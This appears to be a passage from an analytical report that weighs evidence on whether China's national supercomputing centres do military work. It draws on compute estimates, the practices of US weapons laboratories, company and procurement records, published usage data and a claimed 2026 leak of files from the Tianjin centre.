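The 5 per cent allows for the time that processors spend waiting for data from memory, and it may be too high. LineShine, at the national centre in Shenzhen, was the world's fastest computer in November 2026, with 2.198 exaflops on Linpack. It reached only 22 petaflops, or 1 per cent of that speed, on HPCG, a benchmark that depends much more on memory, according to Qazinform's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500 global ranking* (2026). At 1 per cent efficiency, the example would take 11.6 days.

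Now suppose that two users each submit such a run, one for an airliner and one for a missile.

| | Airliner | Missile |
|---|---|---|
| **In the job record** | | |
| Operations | 10^21 | 10^21 |
| Running time | 2.3 days | 2.3 days |
| Memory, at 0.1 to 1 kilobyte per cell | 10 to 100 terabytes | 10 to 100 terabytes |
| Program | General flow solver | General flow solver |
| **In the input files** | | |
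| Shape | Wings and fuselage | Slender body |
| Air speed | About 250 metres per second | About 2,000 metres per second |
| Air model | Ordinary gas | Hot, possibly reacting gas |

The hot-gas chemistry could make the missile run need more computation per cell. But its user could choose fewer cells, and the airliner's user could choose more, so nobody could tell the purpose from the running time either. A real job record also contains an account name and a project title, which may help if the user was honest. To identify the missile with any confidence, someone would have to look at the input or the results.

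### The American weapons laboratories

The best-documented case of one institution using supercomputers for both science and weapons is American. After the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, its weapons designers could no longer settle questions by exploding a device. In *How US nuclear testing moratorium launched a supercomputing revolution* (C4ISRNET, 2022), a contributor from Los Alamos wrote that the moratorium created an unprecedented demand for scientific computing. China last announced a nuclear test in 1996, so its designers have presumably had a similar need for computing.

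Livermore's main weapons computer is El Capitan, which has a theoretical peak of 2.79 exaflops. Staff at all three weapons laboratories use it for classified simulations. *Introducing El Capitan* (2024), an article in Livermore's magazine Science & Technology Review, describes a smaller machine, Tuolumne, with the same type of chips and a peak of nearly 300 petaflops. Researchers use Tuolumne for unclassified work in fields such as astrophysics, energy and disease treatment, according to the article. Axios' *Up close with the world's largest supercomputer* (2025) reported that the two machines are in the same data centre.

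Livermore physicists run MARBL, a program that simulates burning plasma, radiation and compressible flow, on both Tuolumne and El Capitan. They used a fusion simulation on Tuolumne to prepare the program for larger runs on El Capitan. Much of the software that such programs rely on is also shared. The Exascale Computing Project, which ran from 2016 to 2024, brought together researchers from the NNSA and the Energy Department's Office of Science, which funds basic research. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, coordination between that project and the weapons programme helped prepare the software on which El Capitan's national security applications run.

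The sibling machines differ in whether their work is classified, which is only loosely related to its purpose. Livermore has another unclassified computer, RZAdams, that supports work on conventional weapons as well as fusion. An outsider therefore can't conclude that a machine's users are all civilians just because it is unclassified.

A single computer can also move from open science to weapons work. Los Alamos installed Venado in 2024, and during its first year researchers used it to study materials, disease treatment and the resilience of electricity grids. One team aimed to train a single model that could describe any material, even in extreme conditions, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. In 2025 the laboratory moved the machine to a classified network, where its tasks include studying how plutonium ages. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) stated that it had planned this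 move from the start, so someone who saw only the first year's open research could have misjudged the machine's purpose.

AI has drawn scientific and weapons computing closer together. Since August 2025, Venado has run OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on the classified network. Livermore researchers have built a language-model assistant that turns a designer's request into input files for MARBL and launches the runs on El Capitan or Tuolumne. In one demonstration, it started from a hand drawing of a fusion capsule and ran thousands of simulations of different shapes. MARBL still did the physics calculations that the language model selected. This is consistent with the National Academies' *National Nuclear Security Administration Cannot Continue With Business as Usual*, which expected that AI would probably complement simulation in the weapons programme rather than replace it.

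In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which aims to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers, AI and research in one platform. As of July 2026, Los Alamos and Sandia were to lead 13 of its projects, including work on fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals (Horwath, *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission*, 2026). The NNSA planned to use the shared AI infrastructure for its own research challenges (ExchangeMonitor, *Gil*, 2026). Tri-Valley CAREs, an advocacy group that monitors Livermore, argues that the public should watch the laboratory's role in Genesis closely because it combines classified data, experimental facilities and computing power for weapons work.

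The next two machines at Los Alamos will also serve both weapons work and science. The laboratory will use Mission to assess and modernise the nuclear stockpile, and Vision for AI in "national security, energy, and science" (NNSA, 2025). NNSA (2026) expects them to be in full operation in 2027 and 2028.

If China organised its weapons computing as the United States does, its most secret calculations would run on closed machines inside the weapons complex, and a national centre that sells time to universities would resemble Tuolumne. This counts somewhat against the 2015 claim about the Tianhe machines. But weapons scientists could still use such a centre to develop programs or study the unclassified physics of fusion and metals, and BIS's phrase "nuclear explosive activities" may be broad enough to include some of that work. The American example cannot show which arrangement China chose.

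### How much computing weapons need

Scientific and weapons calculations share equations, so almost every large scientific computer could be put to military use. The German machine Jupiter, which Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) put at 1.0 exaflop and fifth in the world, could also run a re-entry calculation. This overlap exists whether or not anyone does weapons work on a machine, so it is very weak evidence that someone does. Evidence about a particular centre has to come from its users, contracts or data.

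A weapons programme may not need a machine of this class, because a large loss of computing power causes a fairly modest loss of detail. If the engineer in the flow example halves the width of the cells, there are eight times as many, and the engineer must also halve the time step so that a disturbance cannot skip over a cell. The run then takes 16 times as long, about 37 days instead of 2.3. Conversely, a computer 16 times slower could finish in the original 2.3 days with cells twice as wide.

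Simulating two dimensions instead of three saves much more computing time. If the object is symmetrical about an axis, a two-dimensional slice needs about 22 million cells of the same width instead of 100 billion. With the other assumptions unchanged, the run takes 43 seconds. However, the program cannot then represent anything that breaks the symmetry, including real turbulence.

Early American weapons designers used programs that worked in only one or two dimensions and adjusted them to match the results of nuclear tests, according to the National Academies. These programs could predict the effect of small changes to a tested design but were unreliable for anything very different. The Wisconsin Project's *Designing the Third World Bomb* cites a US Energy Department estimate that the high-explosive part of a 1955-vintage weapon took about 180 physical tests to design. By the time of the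 article, when Cray supercomputers were the standard of comparison, computation had reduced that number to fewer than five. Computing and testing can therefore partly replace each other, and a country that still tests can manage with much less computing.

The thresholds that worried US officials have also moved a great deal. In 2000 the Senate Armed Services Committee asked about the security implications of freer exports of computers rated between 2,000 and 40,000 million theoretical operations per second. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Response to Senate Armed Services Committee Request for Information* (2000) examined the usefulness of machines, from desktop PCs to the largest supercomputers, for nuclear weapons design. An ordinary laptop now exceeds the top of the committee's range, 4 × 10^10 operations per second.

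The American laboratories still do much of their work on modest hardware. A routine one-dimensional run uses one node, a unit with a few processors, for minutes or hours, and a routine two-dimensional run uses 4 to 32 nodes for up to a week. Many university clusters are larger than that. Larger three-dimensional runs need a petaflop-range machine. One took 5.8 days on about three-quarters of Sierra, Livermore's 125-petaflop computer, and another occupied part of a Los Alamos machine for six months. Tianhe-2, at 33.86 petaflops, was fast enough for some serious three-dimensional work, so the 2015 claim is technically plausible.

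The National Academies concluded that American weapons work would need more than exascale computing. Its committee relied heavily on figures from the laboratories, which have an interest in larger machines, but its reasoning is sound. Without new tests, designers who depart from a proven weapon need more detailed physics simulations to trust the result. The extra computing is needed for confidence in changed or ageing weapons. A country can have nuclear weapons without an exascale computer, and several built them long before such computers existed.

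A fast computer is also of limited use on its own. *High Performance Computers*, a late-1990s report by a select committee of the US House of Representatives, judged that China was already using such machines for nuclear weapons applications. It noted that China would also need to obtain application software and weapon test data to get the full benefit. By then, China's weapons laboratory had decades of its own test results, which no civilian supercomputing centre could have supplied.

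## Military ties in ownership, company and purchase records

Ties between a supercomputer and the Chinese military can vary widely in strength. The strongest is formal control, where a military body owns or commands an organisation. A commercial sale to or from the military is a weaker tie, because the seller may not know or care what the buyer does with the goods. Indirect links, such as a shared city, a former employee or a common supplier, are weaker still. Much of the evidence comes from company filings, business registers and tender notices, which anyone who reads Chinese can check.

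### NUDT and the Jiangnan Institute

Nobody seriously disputes that the military controls NUDT. The university answers to the Central Military Commission, which commands the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Its president in 2021 and his predecessor were both PLA generals, according to the Washington Post investigation *China Builds Advanced Weapons Systems Using American Chip Technology* (Nakashima and Shih, 2021; republished by the University of Colorado Boulder, 2021).

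In 2019 the Bureau of Industry and Security said the Jiangnan Institute was owned by the 56th Research Institute of the General Staff. That name was outdated, because China had dissolved the General Staff in a reorganisation three years earlier. Kris Yotam Wiki's *Jiangnan Computing Lab*, a weak source because it copies a Wikipedia article, treats the two institutes as one body and places it in the PLA's Cyberspace Force. The sources disagree about how the two institutes are related, but the Jiangnan Institute is military in either case.

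Military control of a computer's builder does not automatically extend to its operator. NUDT can build a computer for a city government and have no say in who uses it afterwards. It can also keep a great deal of influence, for instance by supplying the engineers who maintain the machine, which an ownership record would not show.

### What Sugon disclosed

BIS wrote that Sugon had publicly acknowledged military users, but did not say where. One such acknowledgement is in the October 2014 prospectus for Sugon's first public sale of shares, *首次公开发行股票招股说明书* (2014), which lists national defence among the company's main customer sectors, along with government, energy, the internet and education. Sugon had a sales division for the military industry and, since December 2010, had held a certificate under the Chinese quality standard for weapons and equipment. The company and its directors accepted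 legal liability for false statements in the prospectus, which makes it more reliable than advertising.

The prospectus also lists the largest customers in each line of business, with some names partly hidden. "A certain department" of the Second Academy, a state-owned developer of air-defence missiles, was the final customer for 4.3 million yuan of general-purpose servers in 2012. A department of the Fifth Academy, which builds satellites and crewed spacecraft, bought high-performance computers for 5.5 million yuan in 2013 and may have wanted them for a civilian spacecraft.

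A much bigger customer, listed only as "a certain unit 1", bought about 125 million yuan of equipment directly from Sugon between 2011 and 2013, including about 101 million yuan of high-performance computers. According to The Wire China's *GoLaxy in the News* (2025), military and intelligence agencies often use the label "A Unit" to conceal their identities in procurement records. Sugon named the police departments of Shaanxi and Tianjin in the same tables, so unit 1 was presumably more sensitive than a police force. It was probably a military or intelligence body, but Sugon didn't disclose in the prospectus which one it was or what it calculated.

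These were large orders. A Shenzhen city commission paid Sugon about 328 million yuan in 2011 and 2012, mainly for the Dawning 6000 supercomputer. Unit 1 spent almost a third as much on high-performance computers. That could have bought one substantial machine or, at the 2013 average price of about 680,000 yuan, well over a hundred systems. The prospectus does not list how many Unit 1 bought.

Sugon did most of its business with other customers. The search company Baidu provided 15 per cent of its revenue in 2013, and unit 1's direct purchases provided less than 3 per cent. Sugon divided its revenue among small and medium-sized companies, public services, government and energy. It did not list defence separately, so an outsider cannot calculate the military share.

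Sugon was more forthright on its website, where as late as December 2016 it described contributing to national defence and security as its "fundamental mission", according to The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Tried to Stop China Acquiring World-Class Chips. China Got Them Anyway* (June 2019). The newspaper noted that Sugon also made computers for civilian use. Together, the website and the prospectus largely support the American claim about military users, but they provide less evidence about military uses. The prospectus mentions aircraft simulation only in general lists that also include climate modelling and gene sequencing.

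Sugon was formally under civilian control, so its documented military tie is commercial. Before the share sale, its controlling shareholder, with 33 per cent, was an asset-management company of the Institute of Computing Technology, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

The Pentagon tried to unwind a February 2016 deal in which the American chip designer AMD licensed its x86 technology to joint ventures involving Sugon for $293 million plus royalties. AMD said that the ventures' contracts limited their processors to certain non-military applications, according to CRN's *AMD Disputes WSJ Story Claiming Chinese Joint Ventures Sidestepped U.S. Regulations*. Sugon was still advertising its defence mission ten months after the deal. Both sides may have agreed to the limit sincerely, but it is poor evidence of where the chips ended up, because a later buyer of a server would not have signed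 the contract.

### Phytium and the aerodynamics centre

Phytium's processors were covered by another such promise and ended up in a military computer. Nakashima and Shih traced them to the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Center (CARDC) in Mianyang, where the nuclear weapons academy is also based. A PLA major general directed CARDC in 2021, although its website showed him in civilian clothes. The United States had listed CARDC in 1999 for contributing to missile proliferation.

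The evidence that CARDC used the chips is good, because it comes from CARDC. The centre unveiled a petascale computer in May 2016, and in papers from 2018 and 2019 its scientists noted that they had done their calculations with Phytium's 1500 and 2000 series. (The article describes a petascale machine as performing a trillion calculations per second, which is a thousand times too low.)

It is less certain what the machine calculated. The papers do not discuss hypersonic weapons. Former US officials and Western analysts, many of whom the reporters did not name, said the computer simulates heat and drag on hypersonic vehicles. Their claim is very plausible. CARDC says it has 18 wind tunnels, and Tai Ming Cheung of the University of California at San Diego called it "a beating heart" of Chinese hypersonic research. Iain Boyd of the University of Colorado Boulder said engineers in this field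 have to analyse hundreds to thousands of combinations of heat, lift and drag, which could take a decade without supercomputers. But CARDC's machine was also meant for work on other aircraft, and the published record does not show how much of its time went to each.

Phytium did not answer the reporters' repeated questions. Alchip, a Taiwanese company, completed Phytium's chip designs and dealt with the manufacturer TSMC on its behalf. Alchip's chief financial officer said Phytium had signed an agreement that its chips were not for military use. Phytium had also told Alchip that its clients were civilians and that both series were for commercial servers and personal computers. CARDC's papers are hard to reconcile with these assurances, unless an intermediary bought the chips and Phytium did not know their destination. TSMC said it was not aware of any of its products being destined for military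 use. The trade was legal at the time because Phytium was not yet on the Entity List.

Phytium's ownership also connects it to the military, though less directly. According to business registration records, it began in August 2014 as a joint venture of China Electronics Corporation, the Tianjin city government and the national supercomputing centre in Tianjin. Nakashima and Shih describe that centre as a laboratory run by NUDT, a military university. If they are right, NUDT had an indirect stake in Phytium from the start. Ownership of the shares has since changed, and the reporters found that the shareholders often had links to the PLA.

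Eric Lee of the Project 2049 Institute, an American think tank, told the newspaper that most of Phytium's executives were former military officers from NUDT. Their backgrounds suggest close links to the university but do not establish that the army controls the company. Any Chinese chip company would naturally recruit engineers who learned to design processors at NUDT, and former officers do not necessarily take orders from the army.

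Nakashima and Shih wrote, citing government records, that Phytium's main clients were the Chinese state and military. The South China Morning Post's *China’s blacklisted supercomputer organisations* lists commercial clients from Phytium's website, including Baidu, the telecoms company ZTE and the surveillance-camera maker Hikvision. The two accounts are compatible, since Caixin's figure of 80 per cent for government clients in 2020 leaves room for commercial ones. But none of these sources separates the army from ministries and city offices. The chips in CARDC's computer remain the best-documented case of Phytium's products being sold, or resold, to the military.

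### Purchase records

Chinese public institutions publish many of their tenders and the names of the winning bidders. Researchers searching these notices for foreign products or listed buyers have repeatedly found that weapons developers acquire American technology through Chinese resellers.

The most important example is CAEP, the nuclear weapons academy. Citing procurement documents, the Wall Street Journal reported in January 2023 that CAEP had bought chips made by Intel, Nvidia and other American companies at least a dozen times in two and a half years, despite its listing. The chips were widely used in data centres and personal computers. Many went to a laboratory for computational fluid dynamics, the simulation of flows, though the purchases do not show which flows it simulated. The purchases show that China's weapons designers were equipping their own computers and did not depend entirely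 on time at a national centre.

Missile developers have bought American products in a similar way. Joselgina's *Development of Chinese Hypersonic Missile Supported by Advanced US Technology* summarises an October 2022 Washington Post analysis of contracts and Chinese government documents. The analysis found that since 2019 about 50 American companies had sold more than 300 technologies through intermediaries to dozens of Chinese organisations involved in hypersonics and missiles. The total counts products and does not measure computing power.

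In July 2026 The Wire China compared Nvidia's online directory of partner companies, which includes more than 120 in China, with a database of Chinese government procurement records. At least 23 of the partners had won bids since 2022 to supply organisations that the United States had listed for military ties. The buyers included five of the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities known for military research, as well as subsidiaries of three large defence contractors and a unit of the PLA.

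The figure of 23 is based on contract awards, which identify the winning bidder but do not prove that anyone delivered the goods. Some tenders asked for Nvidia chips or equivalent specifications, but the records did not show that every deal included Nvidia products, so a partner may have sold a listed university only storage and cabling. The Wire China used the directory as it stood at publication, so a company could have won its contract in 2022 and joined Nvidia's network later. Its chart of the deals also counts buyers whose names the authorities had concealed. Such buyers are generally sensitive state organisations, but not necessarily military ones.

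Other limits make the count too low. The study missed partners with no procurement information in the database, and the most secret purchases presumably never appear in public tenders.

Nvidia replied that any company could join its partner network and that joining did not mean receiving Nvidia products. That is a fair point about the directory, but it does not explain the tenders that specified Nvidia chips. Nvidia added that China had millions of domestic chips, "more than enough for every military use". This does not show that military buyers prefer domestic chips, and the tenders suggest that some do not.

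One of the partners, Changkuai Computing, has links to the supercomputer makers. It says it was founded in 2023, and its website registration number belongs to Hygon, the chip company in Sugon's group. All ten of its recent patent applications list the same three inventors' names, which also appear on patents from Sugon and from Nettrix, a company founded by former Sugon executives. The matching names and registration number are unlikely to be a coincidence and suggest that the companies work closely together. They do not establish who owns Changkuai, and the findings include no sign of a military customer.

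The contracts that listed or military-affiliated buyers awarded to Nvidia's partners were also small, averaging about 1.7 million yuan ($250,000). Northwestern Polytechnical University, one of the Seven Sons, paid 874,700 yuan for two of Nvidia's H200 chips in October 2026. At that price, the average contract would buy fewer than four chips.

Reuters reported the university's purchase in November 2026. The university had been on the Entity List since 2001 and bought the chips through a company called Shaanxi Bosuan Network Technology, according to a summary by Attack of the Fanboy. Reuters found the transaction in a procurement record the university had posted on its own website. The record is stronger evidence than a match between two databases because the buyer itself identified the chip, the price and the reseller, but it doesn't show what the university did with the chips.

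Two H200s have a combined theoretical speed of about 0.13 petaflops in double precision. Tianhe-2 was some 250 times faster in 2013. The two chips could train a modest AI model or run a routine simulation. The university had also signed five contracts that year to rent computing capacity that used H200 chips, which may be the more important finding. A tenant can use far more chips than it could buy, and a search for chip purchases would miss them because they stay in someone else's data centre. A military customer of a national supercomputing centre would not need to buy any hardware either.

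### Military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion is a Chinese policy of getting the armed forces and the civilian economy to share technology, staff and facilities. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015, and in 2017 he became head of a new central commission to direct it. The sharing is supposed to go both ways, so a private chip company may win military orders and a military laboratory may turn its research into a commercial product. Phytium fits the policy well because it has NUDT engineers, state owners and a market for office computers.

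Grevatt (2021), writing for the defence publisher Janes, described the April 2021 supercomputing listings as the Biden administration's first move against this strategy. Some argue that the policy shows every civilian institution serves the military, since the Communist Party can direct state institutions without a contract and Chinese law requires organisations to support intelligence work. On this view, a supercomputing centre in Shenzhen or Zhengzhou is a military asset because the PLA could use it on request, so it is pointless to look for an actual military customer.

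The argument shows that the military could probably get access to a centre, but not that it has done so. A government adopts a fusion strategy because its military and civilian sectors are not yet fused, and having that goal is poor evidence of achieving it. Access does not seem to have been automatic. Chen reported in *Chinese supercomputer 'too slow' to compete in race for hypersonic weapons* that Ye Youda, a key scientist on a hypersonic weapon project at the state aerodynamics laboratory in Mianyang, had complained in the journal Chinese Science Bulletin that the project was short of computing power. Its supercomputer was a tenth as fast as its American counterpart, at a time when China had some of the world's most powerful machines.

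If the military could use any civilian computer on demand, a priority weapons project should not have had this problem. But secrecy rules may have kept the work off shared machines, or Ye may have been arguing for a bigger budget. The problem he described would also have been a reason to seek time at a national centre, so his complaint does not rule out military use of the centres.

Commercial links between civilian companies and armed forces are common outside China too. TSMC made chips for the American F-35 fighter as well as for the Chinese chip designer Phytium, but these sales do not make it part of either country's military. Military-civil fusion is a good reason to investigate a Chinese centre more closely than a German one, but concluding that the centre has military ties still requires evidence about the centre itself.

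### The seven centres compared

Among the national centres, the one in Tianjin has by far the closest documented military ties. It has a stake in Phytium, and NUDT reportedly manages it, though the reporters cited no document for this. In 2021 the centre was developing the Tianhe-3 supercomputer with NUDT, Phytium and CARDC, according to the article that the University of Colorado Boulder republished. Joint development with CARDC, a military aerodynamics centre, is a closer tie than an ordinary sale, but it does not show that CARDC ran weapons calculations in Tianjin.

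| Centre | Closest tie in ownership, company and purchase records | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Tianjin | Reportedly run by NUDT; co-founder of Phytium; joint work with CARDC | Formal control, if the press account is right |
| Changsha, Guangzhou | NUDT built their Tianhe machines | Supply by a military builder |
| Wuxi | Sunway TaihuLight, which some sources credit to the Jiangnan Institute | Supply, probably by a military builder |
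| Jinan | Sunway BlueLight, from the builder that TOP500 names for TaihuLight | Supply, probably by a military builder |
| Shenzhen | Long-term technical support from Sugon | Proximity, through a supplier with military customers |
| Zhengzhou | None found | None |

The entries for Wuxi and Jinan depend on the identity of one supplier. TOP500's *National Supercomputing Center in Jinan* and *National Supercomputing Center in Wuxi* both name the National Research Center of Parallel Computer Engineering & Technology as the builder. Other sources credit TaihuLight to the Jiangnan Institute. The two names probably refer to overlapping organisations, but no ownership record in these sources confirms this.

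TaihuLight was built with civilian money, provided jointly by the science ministry, Jiangsu province and the city of Wuxi, the South China Morning Post reported. The newspaper listed the Wuxi centre's fields as biomedicine, marine science, oil and gas exploration and financial analysis. It listed similarly civilian work for the other three centres in the 2021 round, except for information security in Jinan and "high-end equipment" in Zhengzhou, either of which could include military projects.

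No known ownership, company or purchase record shows a military owner or customer for the centres in Wuxi, Jinan, Shenzhen, Zhengzhou, Changsha or Guangzhou. This absence is better evidence against military ownership than against military use. Ownership by the army would probably leave some trace in a business register, but a military customer might leave none, especially if the centre gave it free computing time or the tender called it "A Unit". The Shenzhen centre had served more than 30,000 clients by 2021, so a few military ones would be very hard for outsiders to find.

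## Who uses the centres: published research and the leaked Tianjin files

Ownership and purchase records show little about what a supercomputer is used for. Better evidence comes from the research that users publish and, since February 2026, from files that a seller claims to have stolen from the Tianjin centre. These sources are biased in opposite directions, because scientists publish civil work much more readily than military work, while someone selling stolen data has a strong incentive to show buyers weapons material first.

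### Prizes and everyday jobs on the Sunway machines

Teams using Sunway machines won the Gordon Bell Prize, the best-known award in scientific supercomputing, for simulations of the global atmosphere (2016), an earthquake (2017) and a random quantum circuit (2021). Researchers use the last task to compare quantum computers with ordinary ones. The 2016 award was the first for a Chinese team since the prize began in 1987, according to China Daily's *Wuxi-made supercomputer maintains the title as world's fastest*. The Tianjin centre lists all three wins in its training slides, *超算使用基础及技巧概述*, although it runs the rival Tianhe machines.

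Prize entries are a poor guide to ordinary use, because contestants pick a problem that can fill a whole machine and describe their work in public. *Full Lifecycle Data Analysis on a Large-scale and Leadership Supercomputer* (Yang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) is the closest thing to a published breakdown of everyday use. It analyses monitoring data from Sunway TaihuLight between April 2017 and December 2022, covering 6.26 million jobs by 1,077 users. Three of the six authors had posts at the Wuxi centre, so they had unusually good access to its records and a reason to be careful with them.

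Ten applications took up about 75 per cent of the computing. Five of them (CESM, WRF, GRAPES, WW3 and COAWST) model the weather, climate or sea. VASP calculates how electrons behave in materials, and Incompact3d simulates turbulent flow. The purpose of FBA and KRPs is hard to tell from their abbreviations.

The most relevant name to this question is GKUA, which probably stands for the gas-kinetic unified algorithm, a method for computing the flow around a vehicle as it descends from space into denser air. Engineers could use it for a returning capsule or a warhead. Yang and colleagues do not report who ran it, how much of the 75 per cent it used, or how computing time was divided between civil and military users. They also say the centre reserved two of its three file systems for "VIP" users but do not identify them. These users may simply have been the largest customers.

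The reported total of about 4 billion core hours probably counts each group of 65 cores as one. A core hour is one processor core working for one hour, and TaihuLight has 10.6 million cores, so it could complete 4 billion core hours in 16 days. With cores counted in groups, the recorded jobs would have filled roughly half of the machine's capacity over the period, which is believable. If the total counted every core separately, the data would have to omit nearly all of the machine's work.

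The breakdown is also out of date. Most of the ten applications used over 90 per cent less time on TaihuLight in 2022 than before. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to users moving to a newer Sunway machine, for which they give no comparable figures.

### Clients in Guangzhou and Tianjin

Choi Min-seok's *주요 초고성능컴퓨팅센터의 활용 현황*, a 2021 survey for a South Korean research institute, compared 12 supercomputing centres around the world. Its information on the Chinese centres came from their own websites. It left out the Wuxi centre, which then had the world's fourth-fastest computer, because Choi could not find information about it.

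According to Choi, applicants for time at the Guangzhou centre chose from six fields: atmosphere and ocean, astronomy and geophysics, industrial design and manufacturing, new energy and materials, medicine, and cloud computing for cities. None of these is defence, so an engineer simulating a missile would presumably have applied under industrial design and manufacturing, if such work went through the ordinary form at all.

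The Tianjin centre was more open about work that is close to weapons. Its website gave three examples of aerospace use:

- a direct simulation of how the flow over a hypersonic vehicle becomes turbulent
- a simulation of a supersonic combustion chamber
- design work on the noise that flow creates around propellers

The first is the type of problem Sandia wants to solve for re-entry vehicles, and propeller noise matters to submarines as well as ferries. The centre listed these projects alongside oil exploration, gene analysis, fog warnings and undersea pipelines, and did not say that any of them was military.

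Tianjin's links to NUDT are better documented than those of the other centres. The centre states in its training slides that NUDT and Tianjin's Binhai New Area founded it jointly in 2009, and Choi found that people from the military university sat on its board and influenced its decisions. These ties support part of the Washington Post's description of the centre as a laboratory run by NUDT, but they don't show which jobs the centre runs.

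Published client numbers vary widely. Tianhe-1 had served more than 1,600 clients by the end of 2017, according to Xinhua's *China's supercomputer Tianhe-1 serves 1,600 clients* (2018), and nearly 6,000 a few years later, according to China Daily's *A decade of benefits from supercomputer Tianhe-1*. By April 2026 the centre claimed on its website to have served nearly 10,000 institutions, as the aviation site Fliegerfaust noted in *Tianjin supercomputer breach* (2026). Far fewer people use the system on any one day, just over 1,000 according to the centre's director in Yang's *High-tech center helps in virus fight* (2020).

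These counts cannot show how the centre's computing time is divided among its clients. On TaihuLight, about 55 per cent of jobs were small and together used less than 1 per cent of the computing time. If ten of Tianjin's 6,000 clients were military, they could use almost none of the centre's computing time or most of it.

### Why counting papers understates military use

Sorting the papers that mention a centre by subject would be a poor measure of its military use, because the result would depend mainly on who is allowed to publish.

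Suppose a centre hosts 1,000 projects of equal size, 800 civil and 200 military. Half of the civil projects lead to a paper that names the machine, but only one in 50 of the military projects does. A researcher who counts these papers would find 400 civil and 4 military, and conclude that the military share is 1 per cent when it is 20 per cent. If 600 of the 1,000 projects were military, 94 per cent of the papers would still be civil. These publication rates are invented, and nobody outside China knows the real ones, so the researcher could not correct for them.

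Sorting papers by the authors' employers instead of by subject brings a different error, because it can count civilian research as military. Zheng, Liu and colleagues adapted the Community Atmosphere Model, a civilian climate program, to run on the whole of TaihuLight. The authors came from several universities and from the National Research Center of Parallel Computer Engineering & Technology, which built the machine and probably has military ties. A search for military affiliations could therefore flag this paper.

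Papers in which defence scientists thank a national centre for computing time would be more useful, because they would show who used which machine. CARDC's scientists published similar details when they named the Phytium chips used for their calculations, but those chips were in CARDC's own computer in Mianyang. Even if an NUDT author thanked the Tianjin centre, the work might have been civil research such as astronomy. The open record is therefore good evidence that the centres do a lot of civil science, but it gives little indication of how much other work they do.

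### The files offered for sale in 2026

On 4 February 2026 a user of a criminal forum offered data from China's "National Super-Computing Center" for sale, according to the *February Cybercrime Update* (2026) from SpyCloud, a company that tracks stolen data. SpyCloud concluded from screenshots in the samples that the centre was Tianjin's. Two days later an account called FlamingChina posted samples on the messaging service Telegram. Yee's CNN article, *A hacker has allegedly breached one of China’s supercomputers*, brought the story to a wide audience in April.

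At least three outsiders examined samples of the leaked files and gave their opinions publicly: SpyCloud, Dakota Cary of the security company SentinelOne, and Marc Hofer, a security researcher who writes the blog NetAskari. Most later coverage repeats these three, and Hofer's comments to CNN and the NetAskari posts are one person's opinion, so there has been less independent checking than the number of articles suggests.

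| | Seen in the samples | Claimed by the seller | Verified by anyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | A few gigabytes | More than 10 petabytes | No |
| Origin | Screenshots of internal directories and user credentials; a manual for a system called HPC1 | A national supercomputing centre | No, though reviewers found it credible |
| Subjects | Weapon effects, aerodynamics, stealth, radar | Also bioinformatics, fusion simulation and other fields | No |
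| Organisations | None that the reviewers named | Two state aircraft makers, AVIC and COMAC, and NUDT | No |

The most clearly military item is a 2025 report on a bunker-busting munition. NetAskari's *China's massive data leak of military secrets* describes models of an aircraft carrier, several bunkers and a HIMARS, the American truck-mounted rocket launcher that Taiwan recently acquired. The sample also contained a short animation. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 reported in *駭客宣稱攻陷中國國家超級計算中心 出售「10PB」海量機密* (2026) that images circulating online showed a study of damage to groups of armoured targets, and another that compared armour of different densities and looked for the best places to hit.

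CNN said the allegedly stolen material included highly classified documents. NetAskari translated a marking on the munition report that classifies it as 秘密 ("secret") for ten years. This is the lowest of China's three grades of state secret, and ten years is normally its maximum term. The report would still be a state secret, but the marking is not evidence that the centre held China's most sensitive work.

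Other files are harder to classify. SpyCloud reported that a folder called AeroStealth held material on aerospace fluid dynamics. Another, "Feiyi", apparently concerned the aerodynamics and stealth of flying-wing aircraft, and contained an unlicensed copy of FEKO, a program for calculating how radio waves scatter. Some files referred to the X-47B, an American stealth drone. Chinese engineers had published research in 2025 that used the X-47B to demonstrate a way of simulating stealth aircraft, so the files could come from similar academic work, or a forger could have taken the idea from published research. NetAskari acknowledged that the radar data may be only weather measurements.

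### What reviewers and doubters concluded

Cary told CNN that the files were "exactly what I would expect to see from the supercomputing center", and that their variety reflected its wide range of customers. A careful forgery would also fit that description. NetAskari judged the samples genuine after looking at part of them, but warned that its author was not a weapons expert and did not know whether the seller had 10 petabytes. Yee reported that several experts initially thought the leak was genuine and that CNN could not verify the data's origin or the seller's claims.

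Hofer later made contact with someone claiming to be FlamingChina, who repeated the 10-petabyte figure and said the data had no buyer yet. Hofer saw screenshots of storage holding about that amount, but no new files. He wrote in *NSCC hack*, on NetAskari, that this was "not irrefutable proof", though he thought the operation more likely real than fake. The screenshots are weak evidence for the figure because they came from the seller, who could charge more for a larger dataset.

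The malware archivist vx-underground was more sceptical, according to PC Gamer's *Hackers claim they've breached a Chinese supercomputer* (2026). The archivist had never heard of FlamingChina and estimated that storing 10 petabytes would cost about $43,000 a month even with the cheapest kind of storage. Both points are reasonable, but neither is much evidence against the samples. A new alias is easy to create, and the storage cost is a reason to doubt the size of the theft but doesn't make a few gigabytes of documents less likely to be authentic.

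Even if the ten-petabyte figure is true, most of the data could be raw simulation output that is almost useless without the input files and someone who understands them. One saved state of the 100-billion-cell flow simulation described earlier takes up 10 to 100 terabytes, so ten petabytes would hold only 100 to 1,000 such states.

Fliegerfaust raised a further doubt about the asking price, which different reports put at $320, $3,000 and hundreds of thousands of dollars. Most of this discrepancy comes from an apparent conversion error and from reports giving prices for different things. SpyCloud converted a price of 10 Monero, a cryptocurrency, to about $320, but 自由時報 valued the same amount at about 120,000 Taiwan dollars, which is between $3,000 and $4,000. SpyCloud's figure looks like the price of a single Monero. 自由時報 also reported that this sum bought only the full list of files, while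 the data would go to the highest bidder. That matches NetAskari's $3,000 for a look at the list and CNN's much higher price for everything.

Fliegerfaust's broader conclusion, that the breach is plausible but unproven, seems right. No independent investigator has published a check of the files' origin, and the seller has not released a full list of them. The samples are probably authentic, since three reviewers with relevant experience found no signs of fabrication. There is little reason to rely on the 10-petabyte figure or the list of organisations.

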